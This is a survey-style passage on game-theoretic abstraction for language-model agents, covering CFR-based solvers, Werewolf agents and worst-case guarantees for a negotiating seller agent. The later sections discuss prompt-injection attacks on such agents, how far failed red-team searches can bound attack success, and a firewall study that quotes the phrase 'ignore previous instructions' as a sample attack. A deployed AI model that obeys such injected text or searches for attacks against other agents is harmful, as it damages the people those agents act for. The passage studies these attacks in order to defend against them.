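Bounds are easiest to obtain when actions are numbers. In *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2015) let players choose any point in an interval, while the analyst keeps only a few of those points. An equilibrium of the smaller game is then an ε-equilibrium of the full one, where ε is twice the largest payoff error plus a term for any change in the probabilities of chance events. The payoff error is doubled because the payoff from deviating and the payoff from staying can each be off by that much.

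Suppose the seller names any price from $0 to $100 and the buyer accepts or refuses. With ten evenly spaced prices ($5, $15 and so on up to $95), every possible price is within $5 of a listed one. Each side's gain from a sale changes dollar for dollar with the price, so the payoff error is at most $5 and ε is at most $10. With 100 evenly spaced prices, ε is at most $1. Kroer and Sandholm prove that even spacing minimises the bound if payoffs change by no more than a fixed amount per unit of distance and any continuous chance events are uniformly distributed.

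The theorem also requires the same moves to be available after every choice in the interval. The seller's single offer meets this condition, since the buyer can accept or refuse at any price. Poker bets don't, because a large bet leaves fewer chips for later raises. This may explain why strong poker programs spaced their bets unevenly, for example at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 times the pot. Similarly, if a conversation's total length is limited, a long message leaves less room for replies.

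*A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) covers games with any number of players, whether zero-sum or not. It gives an exact formula for the error an abstraction introduces, but the formula depends on the strategies the smaller game produces, so the analyst can't use it to choose classes in advance.

The same paper shows that an abstraction can fail even when the payoffs match exactly. In a simplified version of its example, a coin toss selects one of two identical games. Player 1 goes left or right, and Player 2 then decides whether Player 1 gets v or nothing. Player 2 gains nothing either way. Player 2's strategy is to reward left after heads and right after tails. If Player 1 sees the coin, they always get v, but if they treat heads and tails as the same, they average v/2. A seller's agent could make this mistake by grouping two messages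 as "complaint about condition" when one buyer wants a discount and the other wants a photograph. The loss comes from merging messages the agent reads, so comparing the payoffs of messages it sends won't reveal it.

A valid bound can still be far larger than the true error. In experiments with a small dice-based poker game, *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) reports theoretical bounds between about 1 and 100 times the measured error. Weighting errors by how often they occur can tighten a bound. For example, weighting by probability makes a pair of aces much closer to a pair of kings than to a pair of twos. A worst-case measure treats both differences as equal, because in each case some opposing hand beats the lower pair but loses to the aces.

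### Adding actions while solving

The analyst can begin with a few actions and add others as the calculation shows they are needed, instead of fixing the classes in advance. *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2015) does this with an algorithm in which simulated players learn from regret. An action's regret is how much more the player would have earned in total by always choosing it.

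Regret relative to actions on the list grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, but regret relative to a useful missing action grows in proportion to the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the square root is 100, while a missing action worth an extra 0.1 per round has produced a regret of 1,000. The algorithm adds an action when the expected fall in average regret outweighs the slowdown in every later round.

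A new action has no history, and restarting the calculation would waste the earlier rounds. Brown and Sandholm therefore treat the action as if it had always been available but never chosen. Since nobody had reached that part of the game, they can choose how the opponent would have played there. They solve a small auxiliary game to find sensible replies, because poor replies would give the new action very high regret. If its regret is still too high, they reduce the weight of the earlier rounds. The strategies then converge to an equilibrium of the full zero-sum game, even in some games with infinitely many actions.

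They tested the method on a version of Leduc hold'em that allows any bet from 1 to 100 per cent of the pot. The method started with only the smallest and largest bets and checked every five rounds whether to add others. Its best version was less exploitable throughout the run than fixed lists of two, three or five bet sizes, and it kept improving after the fixed lists had levelled off.

This method depends on knowing the regret of actions that are not on the list. In poker, one calculation can cover a whole range of bets because a bet's size scales the later payoffs by a simple formula. No such formula covers every message a seller might write, so a searcher has to propose the missing messages, as in PSRO. The convergence guarantee then holds only if the searcher eventually proposes all the important ones.

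Actions can also be added during play. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) describes a program that responds to an unforeseen bet by adding that exact bet to the game and solving what remains, instead of using action translation, which treats the bet as the nearest known one. Libratus, which beat four top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, combined this method with abstraction. If a buyer's agent offered $50 and a day with its owner's dog, action translation might treat this as an offer of $50. The analyst could instead add the full offer to the game and solve the rest of the negotiation, but would still need to know what the day with the dog is worth to the seller.

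### What an analyst can check for text

The assumptions behind these bounds vary in how easily an analyst can test them on messages.

| Assumption | Can the analyst check it? |
|---|---|
| A particular text earns about as much as its representative | Yes, by running both many times |
| Every text in the class does | Only statistically, for texts from a known source |
| The same moves are available after every text in the class | Yes, if the platform fixes the moves, but not if messages can carry code |
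| Chance events keep the same probabilities | Often, by comparing the tools' outputs |
| Payoffs change gradually with some distance between texts | No, because no known distance ensures it |

Even the first check takes a lot of computation. If gains lie between $0 and $40, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,950 negotiations to estimate one text's average gain to within $1 with 95 per cent confidence. Testing 3,000 texts sampled from one model would take almost nine million negotiations. Even if none beat its representative by more than δ, the result, like that of any failed search, would be limited. It would cover only texts from that model, and up to about one in 1,000 of those could still beat their representative by more than δ. It would also apply to only one reader, so a new version of the buyer's model would require new tests.

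A platform could instead enforce the assumption by replacing every message with a fixed representative of its class before delivery. The difference between texts in a class would then be zero, but the agents would be choosing from a fixed set of messages rather than conversing freely.

Without such a rule, analysts usually group texts by meaning. *LLM Rationalis* (2025) sorted 72 labels for negotiating strategies into 22 clusters using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It chose the number of clusters to make them compact and well separated, and three people who checked a sample of the labels agreed moderately well. This is a reasonable way to describe how agents negotiate, but no step in the grouping compared the strategies' payoffs.

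Texts with the same meaning can have very different payoffs. *MEMO* (2026) gave language models five versions of a prompt for Kuhn poker, a three-card game. The rules and actions were the same in all five, but the style ranged from a gladiator contest to a spy mission. Changing the version reversed the results between some pairs of players and changed the rankings. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), English prompts most often led agents to defect every time, while Vietnamese prompts produced the most unconditional cooperation. Average payoffs also differed. These experiments varied the instructions an agent received, not the messages from its opponent, but both reach the model as text.

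Meaning can still be a good guide if the classes describe a text's role in the game. In *Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026), a language model read the rules of a card game, proposed features such as how close a hand was to the strongest possible one, and scored every hand on them. A standard clustering method then grouped the hands. In two late-stage situations from no-limit Texas hold'em, strategies based on 100 of these groups were up to 62 per cent less exploitable than strategies that grouped hands by expected strength. The approach also beat a simple ranking in a new game that the model could not have seen in training. Li and Huang could establish these results because both games were small enough to compute an exact best response in the ungrouped game. With free-text messages, the analyst can only sample texts and search for exceptions to the grouping.

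## Methods that turn free text into classes, and their results

Researchers have built small games from free text in three main ways: writing lists of instructions by hand, clustering the messages agents write during play, and replacing messages with a choice of which human groups to imitate. Standard solvers can handle all of these games, but it is less clear whether the solutions hold against behaviour outside the classes or describe what agents do when nobody is guiding them.

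### Instructions as actions

Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, treated an instruction to the model, such as "use an assertive tone", as the player's action. Their method has four steps:

1. Write a short list of instructions for the task.
2. Build a game tree in which each move is an instruction and the message the model then writes is a chance event, like a dealt card.
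3. Have a language model read each finished conversation and estimate what both sides earned.
4. Solve the tree and put the recommended instruction in the agent's prompt.

One method defines each class as whatever the model writes under one instruction, so it doesn't have to sort texts into classes. The game therefore leaves out any message that none of the instructions would produce. Researchers tested the method on three tasks with PaLM 2, a model family from 2023. In fruit trading, the instructions set a calm, assertive or submissive tone, or said "any", which gave no guidance. In debates, agents could appeal to logic, authority or emotion. When agents arranged meetings, the instruction named a day to propose.

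Gemp and colleagues solved the trees with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm published in 2007 for games with hidden information. CFR plays a game against itself many times and keeps a running total of regret for every action at each decision point. The player then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the regrets are 6 for assertive, 2 for calm and −1 for submissive, the player will next be assertive with probability 0.75, calm with 0.25 and never submissive. The method is called "counterfactual" because it weights each round by the probability that chance and the other players would lead to that decision point, as if the player had been trying to reach it.

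In a two-player zero-sum game, CFR's average strategy over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium. Trading fruit is not zero-sum, so CFR guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. Gemp and colleagues therefore measured how far the result was from a Nash equilibrium in 200 generated games for each task.

| Task | Gain from switching to the solver's advice | Gain still available when both follow it (NashConv) |
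|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Arranging meetings | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Trading fruit | 0.038 | 0.009 |

The middle column shows how much one of two unguided agents gains by adopting the solver's strategy. The last column, NashConv, shows how much players could gain by abandoning that strategy. In all three tasks, the first gain was about four times the second. NashConv considers only deviations to other listed instructions, so the values in the last column are lower bounds.

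The payoffs also depend on the language model that estimated them. In tests with known answers, its errors averaged 7 per cent of the payoff range for meetings and 6 per cent for fruit. In one conversation that ended without a deal, it wrongly reported a trade of six kiwis for four blueberries. An instruction that led this model to overestimate the payoff would look as good as one that won a better trade.

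### Recognising an instruction in the text

Gemp and colleagues also tested whether a model could tell from a message which instruction had produced it. The smaller PaLM 2 model identified the instruction in 75 of 100 debate messages. The larger model, which they used in the later experiments, was correct for only 47 per cent of messages in debates and 43 per cent in fruit trading, where guessing would give 33 per cent. For meetings it was correct for 26 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for guessing.

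The larger model identified as submissive only 17 per cent of the messages written under the "submissive" instruction, which was the most probable instruction in the first fruit-trading equilibrium. The equilibrium over instructions can still be correct, because the payoffs come from the messages the model wrote, but it is not good evidence that submissive messages do well. Current models probably follow such instructions more reliably, though an analyst would need to check.

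PSRO searched for tones outside the original list, but did not consider any other kind of change. A language model proposed new tones, and the algorithm kept whichever scored best against the current equilibrium. In fruit trading, it added "angry", then "relaxed", then "enthusiastic". The equilibrium moved from mainly submissive to mainly assertive, angry and enthusiastic, so the first solution had depended on which tones the researchers listed.

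The solver's advice did not always transfer to new games. Gemp and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate the solver, then solved a game in which two owners each choose between this guided agent and an unguided one. At equilibrium, the owners chose the guided agent about 76 per cent of the time to trade fruit but only 44 per cent of the time to arrange meetings.

Later work uses shorter or more flexible lists. *GTAlign* (2025) reduces a conversation with an assistant to two user moves, a vague or a detailed question, and three replies: an answer, a clarifying question, or an answer followed by a question. The negotiator in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) writes a new list of five strategies at every turn and states which one it will use. This avoids fixing the options in advance, but a solver would have no stable set of moves.

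### Clusters learned from play

In seven-player Werewolf, the votes and the secret actions at night are already short lists, so only the discussion needs classes. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, derived those classes from the agents' own messages. Their method, Latent Space Policy Optimization (LSPO), repeats four steps:

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct plays 1,000 games against itself. At each turn in the discussion it writes three strategically different messages and sends one at random.
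2. An embedding model turns every message into a list of 1,536 numbers, and a standard clustering algorithm groups similar messages separately for each role.
3. A version of CFR solves the game in which players choose clusters instead of messages. A neural network estimates the regrets because the tree is too large to search in full.
4. The language model trains on pairs of its candidate messages, learning to prefer the one whose cluster did better in the solution.

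The first iteration had three clusters for werewolves and two for every other role, and each later iteration added one. One early werewolf cluster consisted of messages that revealed the speaker's role. It disappeared with training, and new clusters appeared in which werewolves invented investigation results or defended their partner.

These classes are very coarse. By the third iteration a role had at most five clusters, too few to record which of six other players a speaker had accused, although the accusation may decide the vote. Messages that call for different responses can therefore end up in the same class, and the method doesn't check whether they have similar payoffs. CFR also isn't guaranteed to find a Nash equilibrium in a seven-player game, so even its solution to the small game may be exploitable.

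Xu and colleagues tested each agent in 100 games per side against the final version of LSPO. One rival agent chose from 13 predefined moves, such as accusing a particular player or claiming to be the Seer, who can investigate others.

| Agent | Win rate as werewolves (%) | Win rate as villagers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSPO, first iteration | 54 ± 13 | 18 ± 9 |
| LSPO, second iteration | 63 ± 9 | 23 ± 12 |
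| LSPO, third iteration | 73 ± 11 | 27 ± 11 |
| Agent with 13 fixed moves | 66 ± 6 | 21 ± 4 |

The reported ranges overlap between successive iterations, and between the final agent and the fixed-move agent. If the games were independent, the difference between two win rates near 70 per cent would have a standard error of about 6.5 points. The rise in the werewolves' win rate from 54 to 73 per cent is therefore probably real, but the seven-point lead over the fixed-move agent could easily be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of learned clusters, because only LSPO retrained its language model.

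The opponents in these tests wrote messages from outside LSPO's clusters, but nobody trained an opponent to exploit the final agent. LSPO faced more varied opponents in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, in which Zhang and colleagues used it to play Werewolf and reworded its messages. Without the rewording, its overall win rate was 3.6 percentage points higher than that of ReAct, a simple agent that reasons before acting. LSPO won more often than ReAct as a villager (24.9 per cent against 17.5) but less often as a werewolf (72.8 per cent against 79.0).

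Zhang and colleagues also had 16 volunteers play five games each, with six agents in every game. LSPO agents won 41.3 per cent of the time, compared with 40.0 for the people and 20.7 for ReAct. People could say things that fit none of the clusters, so these games are better evidence of robustness than another match between similar agents. But the volunteers weren't looking for weaknesses in LSPO, and two of them hadn't known the rules beforehand. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) retrained LSPO on a model with 72 billion parameters and used it as one of its Werewolf baselines.

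### Wording within a class

A more direct way to test a class is to change a message without changing its class and see whether other players respond differently. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, ran this test on much finer classes than LSPO's. In their version of Werewolf, an agent first chooses a structured speech act, such as recommending that a certain player take a certain action, and the system then puts it into words. The researchers changed only the wording, making it simpler, richer, or more or less polite, and replayed the day from a saved position. They ran 4,335 replays from 30 games.

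Even without any rewriting, 14.2 per cent of the other players' votes changed between runs because the model's replies vary. Simple language changed 4.2 percentage points more votes than a neutral paraphrase, and rich language changed 3.9 points more. Neither difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Simpler language, richer language and politeness had no effect on how much other players trusted the speaker.

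These results support grouping messages by speech act, at least for predicting ordinary play by this model. The politeness test is weaker than the language test because the rewriting sometimes changed the content. In a sample of rewrites, two researchers agreed that only 63 per cent of the polite and blunt ones and 8 per cent of the indirect ones kept the original meaning.

The small effects don't necessarily conflict with *The Stackelberg Speaker*, where rewording helped LSPO win more often. Li and colleagues measured the average effect of a few styles, while Zhang and colleagues trained their model to find persuasive wording. That model could also add arguments, and its messages tended to grow longer. A class can be adequate for predicting typical messages and still contain a few that work much better.

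### Mixtures of human groups

The social-media game of Wang and colleagues avoids classes with sharp edges, because an account's strategy is a set of weights w₁, w₂ and so on, one for each human group. Its payoff is

u(w) = α Σ aᵢwᵢ − β Σ cᵢⱼ(wᵢ + wⱼ)² − γ Σ wᵢvᵢ

The first term rewards reach, where aᵢ is group i's share of the audience. The second penalises inconsistency, summed over every pair of groups, where cᵢⱼ measures how much the two groups' models disagree. The third penalises resemblance to other accounts, where vᵢ is the total weight those accounts give to group i. The platform's ranking rules determine α, β and γ.

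The solution relies on the payoff being concave in the account's own weights, meaning that a mixture halfway between two others is worth at least as much as their average. An account that gives every group some weight is then playing a best response if and only if shifting a little weight between any two groups would gain nothing. Writing that condition for every account produces a system of linear equations. If the solution gives every group positive weight, all M accounts choose the same mixture, apart from a few exceptional values of the coefficients:

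w* = (2βC + (M − 1)γI)⁻¹(αa − λ1)

Here C is a matrix with the disagreements cᵢⱼ off the diagonal and the sum of each row's disagreements on the diagonal, I is the identity matrix, 1 is a vector of ones, and λ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose three groups make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the audience, every pair disagrees by 1, and β and γ are both 1. The formula then gives these weights:

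| Accounts | Reward for reach (α) | Largest group | Middle group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 9 | 71% | 26% | 3% |
| 9 | 9 | 48% | 30% | 21% |

A stronger reward for reach nearly removes the smallest group from the conversation, while more competition brings it back. Wang and colleagues define political exclusion as a group's weight falling below 5 per cent, as it does in the second row.

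The inconsistency penalty applies to groups that disagree with the others, even when an account doesn't mix them. An account that speaks for only one of these three groups is perfectly consistent but has a penalty of 2, while an account that mixes all three equally has a penalty of 4/3. The payoff's concavity depends on penalizing disagreement even without mixing. With two groups, a penalty of 2cw(1 − w), which applies only to mixing, would make the payoff convex. Each account would then do best by choosing a single group, and the formula would no longer give an equilibrium.

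Wang and colleagues applied the formula to groups defined by politics, region and personality. They estimated each group's appeal from how well its model matched people's answers to an opinion survey, rather than from audience shares. Exclusion occurred across broad ranges of the coefficients. In one case, neuroticism had the highest appeal of five personality traits, but a strong inconsistency penalty reduced its weight to nearly zero because its model was the least consistent with the others. In another case, raising the penalty for resembling other accounts greatly reduced exclusion.

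They also report that reasoning models make exclusion worse. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, exclusion covered 4.5 per cent of the coefficient settings for the reasoning version and 0.5 per cent for the ordinary one. But these figures count only settings where an equilibrium gives every group some weight. Their published rates imply that about 55 per cent of settings for the ordinary model and 10 per cent for the reasoning one have no such equilibrium. They say that at least one group gets no weight in those settings. Counting those settings as exclusion would reverse the comparison between these two models, though not the one between the 7-billion-parameter models.

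All these results are calculations from the formula. The disagreement scores come from real language models, but no agent chose its own weights and no audience responded to the posts. No one tested deviations outside the family, such as weights that vary by topic. The exclusion result shows what would follow if accounts had these payoffs and no other options.

### Solvers for numbers, models for words

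Some agents built in 2026 use a solver to set the numbers and a language model to write the messages. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes one that competed in bargaining, price negotiation and persuasion against people and other agents. It used standard economic formulas to set its offers. It chose the moral framing of its messages from five options, such as care or loyalty, favouring those that had worked before while still trying the rest.

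Framing was associated with success mainly where the outcome depended on words. In the persuasion game, a seller advises a buyer who can't see a product's quality. Buyers bought after 65.8 per cent of messages framed around loyalty and 30.9 per cent of those framed around care. Half of the care messages honestly advised against buying, and leaving such messages out narrows the gap from 34.8 to 18.6 percentage points. In bargaining, the association was very weak. In negotiation, it was not statistically significant, and acceptance rates ranged only from 2.8 to 5.1 per cent. These results are correlations, because the agent chose framings according to how well they had been working. They suggest that an analyst of the bicycle sale needs finer message classes for claims about hidden faults than for haggling over a visible price.

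The formulas failed when opponents behaved in ways the theory had left out. In persuasion, the agent started with a rule for how often a seller should recommend a bad product. In the example of the bicycle that may be faulty, the seller would recommend every sound bicycle and two thirds of the faulty ones, which leaves the buyer indifferent about buying. The rule assumes that the buyer knows this rate, that the seller sticks to it, and that no round affects another. Real buyers remembered earlier rounds, and one discovered bluff could suppress purchases for the rest of a game. Arnold then limited bluffing in the early rounds. The agent finished 55th of 198 teams.

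In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same competition to test whether a more detailed description of the opponent helps an agent respond. They sorted behaviour into seven profiles, such as collaborative and competitive, and ten kinds of operation, such as planning and remembering. In simulated persuasion games, the extra detail changed the chosen strategy 64 per cent of the time but barely affected the average score.

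In live persuasion games, a new strategy could still produce the same generic message, and the agent with the extra detail scored 1.5 percentile points lower than the one without it. When the researchers let the detail directly change the message or purchase decision, the agent with the detail scored 7.3 points higher over 866 games. Both 95 per cent confidence intervals include zero, so neither result establishes an effect. A class can affect the outcome only if choosing it changes what the agent says or does, so an analyst should check that it does before refining the classes.

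### Better play and accurate prediction

When a solver's advice improves an agent's results, the agent was not playing an equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues' unguided debaters could gain 0.106 by adopting the solver's strategy, so the solution is useful advice but a poor prediction of how they behave without it. The same applies to LSPO, whose first clusters included werewolves revealing their role. An equilibrium might still predict the behavior of agents after training, or of agents whose owners all use a solver, but that needs to be tested separately.

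Such a test would compare how often the solution uses each class with how often agents choose it in games not used to build the model. None of the three main studies made this comparison. Xu and colleagues report a "prediction accuracy" that rose from 60 to 73 per cent for villagers over the three iterations, but it measures how well Werewolf players guess each other's hidden roles, not whether the small game predicts what players will say.

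## Stating a worst-case guarantee

Suppose the bicycle's owner wants a guarantee that the agent will never sell for less than $40, whatever a buyer writes. An analyst who has solved a small game and run some tests might report that buyers cannot profitably push the price below $40. The analyst could mean any of the claims in this table, and only the last one supports the guarantee.

| Claim | Evidence for it | How a buyer could still succeed |
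|---|---|---|
| No listed deviation is profitable | A solved payoff table | By sending something that isn't on the list |
| Sampled deviations are rarely profitable | Many random tests from one source | By searching, or by using another source |
| No possible deviation is profitable | A proof that covers every message | Only if one of the proof's assumptions is false |

Let g(m) be what the buyer gains by switching to message m. The claim about listed deviations is that g(m) ≤ 0 for every m on the list. The sampling claim is that g(m) > 0 with probability at most q when m comes from a particular source. A worst-case guarantee requires g(m) ≤ 0 for every possible message.

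A guarantee for the seller must also cover messages that hurt the seller without helping the buyer. In a zero-sum game, any message that hurts the seller helps the buyer, but the bicycle sale is not zero-sum. If the buyer persuades the agent to give the bicycle to a stranger, the buyer gains nothing and the seller loses a bicycle worth $40.

### What 1,000 failed attacks establish

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 independent attacks and the seller's agent resists all of them. If a share q of the model's attacks were harmful, the chance of drawing none in 1,000 would be (1 − q)^1000, which is 5 per cent when q is about 0.003 and smaller for any larger q. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that at most about 0.3 per cent of the model's attacks are harmful. This is the 3/n limit for failed searches with n = 1,000. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million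 tests.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has reported. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Thoroughness matters for agents too, because the limit doubles to 0.6 per cent if the program that checks the negotiations detects only half of the harmful ones.

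If the developer tries each attack only once, the limit applies to the success rate per attempt, not to how many of the attacks could succeed if repeated. Suppose every attack the model writes works on average once in 1,000 attempts. A test of 1,000 attacks would then find no successes 37 per cent of the time, although a buyer could eventually succeed with any of them by repeating it.

A buyer who searches for attacks can succeed much more often than 0.3 per cent of the time. If the buyer has a copy of the seller's agent, the buyer can test attacks privately and send only one that works. With a harmful share of 0.3 per cent, the buyer would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a working attack in 1,000 tests. With a share of one in 10,000, the buyer would need 10,000 tests for a 63 per cent chance.

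The developer can still limit how often a buyer succeeds if the buyer searches only a little. A buyer who sends the best of k samples succeeds at most k × 0.3 per cent of the time, because choosing among k samples makes no message more than k times as likely. This limit is 3 per cent when k is 10, but it exceeds 100 per cent and is no longer useful when k is 334 or more.

Even that calculation fails if the buyer writes attacks by hand or trains a different model to find them, as Piche and colleagues did. If only one in 10^400 of the possible messages were harmful, random testing would almost certainly miss them all, but there would still be 10^100 harmful messages for the buyer to find.

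### Guarantees that hold for any text

A proof about every message is possible if the messages can't affect the payoffs directly. Suppose the bicycle can change hands only when a fixed program, separate from the language model, signs a contract. The contract has four typed fields, which accept only certain kinds of value: the item, the price in whole dollars, whether payment has cleared, and what the seller must do. The program signs only if

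- the item is the bicycle,
- the price is at least $40,
- payment has cleared, and
- the seller has to do nothing except hand over the bicycle.

The program never reads the conversation. If it doesn't sign, the seller keeps the bicycle and gains 0. If it signs at price p, the seller gains p − 40, which is at least 0. The seller therefore can't lose money on the sale, whatever the buyer writes. This holds even if a prompt injection takes complete control of the seller's model, because the model can only propose contracts.

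A hostile buyer can always walk away, so no agent can guarantee the seller more than 0. The program guarantees 0, so the value of this worst-case game is 0. Each side has at least 10^500 strategies, but the analyst doesn't need to search them because only four fields matter.

The program would have prevented the average losses that five of the six target models had in *Profit is the Red Team*. Some weaker models accept money-losing contracts, so the check isn't redundant.

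The proof depends on facts about the system around the agent. If the agent can also pay for services or send its owner's data to strangers, a buyer can cause losses without any contract. A payment the buyer can later reverse doesn't count as cleared. The agent must also have no way to change the $40 limit. Negotiating also costs money, so if the developer caps that cost at $1 per negotiation, the guarantee becomes a loss of at most $1.

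A guarantee of 0 is also much less than the owner hopes for. A persuasive buyer may still talk the agent down from $65 to $40. Raising the minimum price protects more of the gain but loses some sales. Suppose a buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $80, and every buyer who can afford the minimum f talks the agent down to it. The seller's average gain is then

(f − 40) × (80 − f)/40

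which is highest at f = 60, where half of the buyers pay and the seller gains $10 on average. Unlike the guarantee of 0, this figure is only as good as the assumption about buyers' limits.

### Keeping the text away from the agent

The signing program limits what the agent can agree to, but the agent still reads everything the buyer writes. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) also protect the agent's decisions by replacing incoming text with typed fields. They argue that a system for detecting manipulation has to anticipate every phrasing, because an attacker needs only one that nobody anticipated.

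Their method has three stages:

1. A language model converts the incoming message into fields such as room type, dates and price per night.
2. An ordinary program checks every field against a fixed specification and deletes anything that doesn't fit.
3. The system replaces names with labels. A hotel named "ignore previous instructions" reaches the assistant as "hotel_3".

A separate filter makes the user's personal data less specific before the assistant sees it, for instance by replacing an exact age with "adult". Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the filters on attacks that try to manipulate the assistant (security attacks) and attacks that try to extract personal data (privacy attacks). With GPT-5 planning a trip, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

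| Protection | Security attacks | Privacy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 88.5% |
| Less specific personal data | 30.8% | 29.3% |
| Typed fields | 1.1% | 20.7% |
| Both | 3.3% | 7.8% |

The difference between 1.1 and 3.3 per cent is within the margin of error. Typed fields stopped nearly all the manipulation, but a fifth of the privacy attacks still worked. The checking program guarantees that the assistant receives only permitted fields with valid values, but not that the values are true or that the assistant will respond sensibly to them. It catches conversion errors only if they break the format, although Abdelnabi and colleagues write that it catches any that remain. If an attacker misled the converter into reporting a false price, the program would pass it as long as it was a valid number.

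This design also loses any offer that has no field. A language model chose the fields, between 112 and 217 for each domain, by reading ordinary conversations, so an offer that appeared in none of them probably has no field. In Project Deal, the design would have lost the offer of a free day with the owner's dog. The assistants covered about as much of their assigned tasks with the filters as without them, but that test would not measure the loss of unexpected offers. The bicycle's seller could forward any offer that doesn't fit the fields to the owner, who would then decide without the program's protection. The method is also unsuitable for an agent whose job is to read arbitrary text, such as a search assistant.

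### Paying by results when some actions are unknown

An owner who hires a company to sell things can't restrict the company to a few fields, but can choose how to pay it. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) presents a theorem that Carroll proved in 2015 for an employer who knows only some of a worker's possible actions. Of all payment rules, one that gives the worker a fixed share of the output gives the employer the highest worst-case profit. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) adds that the true set of actions can be any set that includes the known ones.

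Suppose the owner knows one way to sell a batch of goods, which brings in $100 on average and costs the company $25. If the company receives a share α of the revenue, it can earn 100α − 25 by using this method. It will use a method the owner has never thought of only if that pays at least as much, so the expected revenue R must satisfy αR ≥ 100α − 25. The owner keeps

(1 − α)R ≥ (1 − α)(100 − 25/α)

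The right-hand side is highest at α = ½, which guarantees the owner an expected $25. If the company prefers an unknown method, the owner still expects at least that much, because both are paid from the same revenue.

Liu (2022), in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, found that such contracts remain the best in the worst case when the employer hires a series of workers and discovers new actions by watching them. But according to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, the worst-case shortfall of these contracts relative to the optimal contract grows in proportion to the number of actions.

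The theorem assumes that revenue is never negative and that the company cares about its pay and can't fake the revenue. It doesn't protect against a hostile buyer, because the owner doesn't decide what the buyer earns.

### Players who don't know every move

The contract theorem allows for an employer who hasn't thought of every action. Games with unawareness extend this idea to the players themselves. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) begins with an example in which player A moves either down, which ends the game, or across, which lets player B choose.

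| A's move | B's move | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | None | 1 | 1 |
| Across | Down | 2 | 3 |
| Across | Across | 0 | 2 |

A going across and B going down is a Nash equilibrium. But if A has never thought of B's move down, A expects to get 0 by going across and so goes down. A can't play a best response to a move that A hasn't thought of, so this Nash equilibrium is a poor prediction.

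Halpern and Rêgo replace the single game tree with a collection of trees. One describes the real game, and the others describe the game as some player might see it. Each player has a separate strategy for each tree they might believe to be the real game. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, each of these strategies is a best response in its tree. Halpern and Rêgo prove that such an equilibrium always exists by combining the trees into one standard game in which each player-tree pair is a separate player.

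Their framework also covers uncertainty about what other players are aware of. Suppose both players know every move, but A believes with probability p that B is unaware of B's move down. An unaware B can only go across, which gives A 0. If an aware B would go down, A expects 2(1 − p) from going across and 1 from going down, so A goes across when p is below ½ and down when p is above ½. When A goes down, both players get 1, although A would have got 2 and B 3 if A had gone across. This happens even though both know every move. For every p, there is also an equilibrium in which A goes down because A expects B to go across whether or not B is aware of the move down.

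A player may also suspect that an opponent has a move the player can't identify. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a placeholder move, whose payoffs are the player's guess about what would follow. The bicycle's seller could add a move called "something we haven't thought of", in which the seller gives up the bicycle for nothing, a loss of $40. If an ordinary sale gains $20 and the placeholder occurs with probability r, the seller's expected gain in dollars is 20(1 − r) − 40r = 20 − 60r, so selling through the agent is worthwhile if r is below one third. The developer has to guess both r and the size of the loss.

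### When play reveals new moves

A player who sees an unfamiliar move will remember it. Schipper (2021) argues in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* that this undermines the usual meaning of equilibrium as behaviour that can continue. In Schipper's example, player 1 either does a job or delegates it to player 2. Player 1 knows two of player 2's options, and delegating is better for player 1 under both. But player 1 is unaware of a third option, which gives player 2 a payoff of 10 and player 1 nothing.

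Player 1 delegates, player 2 takes the third option, and both have played sensibly given what they knew. A generalised Nash equilibrium includes this outcome, but it won't happen again because player 1 now knows about the third option and will do the job alone. Further play then reveals nothing new, so the players have reached what Schipper calls a self-confirming game.

Schipper models the whole sequence as a discovery process. After each round, each player's view of the game expands to include any new moves they have seen. For every finite game with unawareness, some process of rational play leads to a self-confirming game. That game has a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players do their best given their beliefs and nothing they observe contradicts those beliefs.

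The players don't need to know every move by then. They may still have different views of the game if nobody's play reveals what the others are missing. A market of agents could therefore look stable for years while an effective attack remains undiscovered. Long stability helps predict ordinary trade, but it guarantees nothing about what happens when a buyer tries something new.

These models describe the players' ignorance but not the analyst's. Halpern and Rêgo's tree for the real game comes from an "omniscient modeler", who knows every player and every move. *Self-Confirming Games* (Schipper, 2017) likewise starts with a finite tree containing all the physical moves. An analyst can use either model to study a buyer's agent that doesn't know about a certain tool, but not to discover an attack that the analyst has missed.

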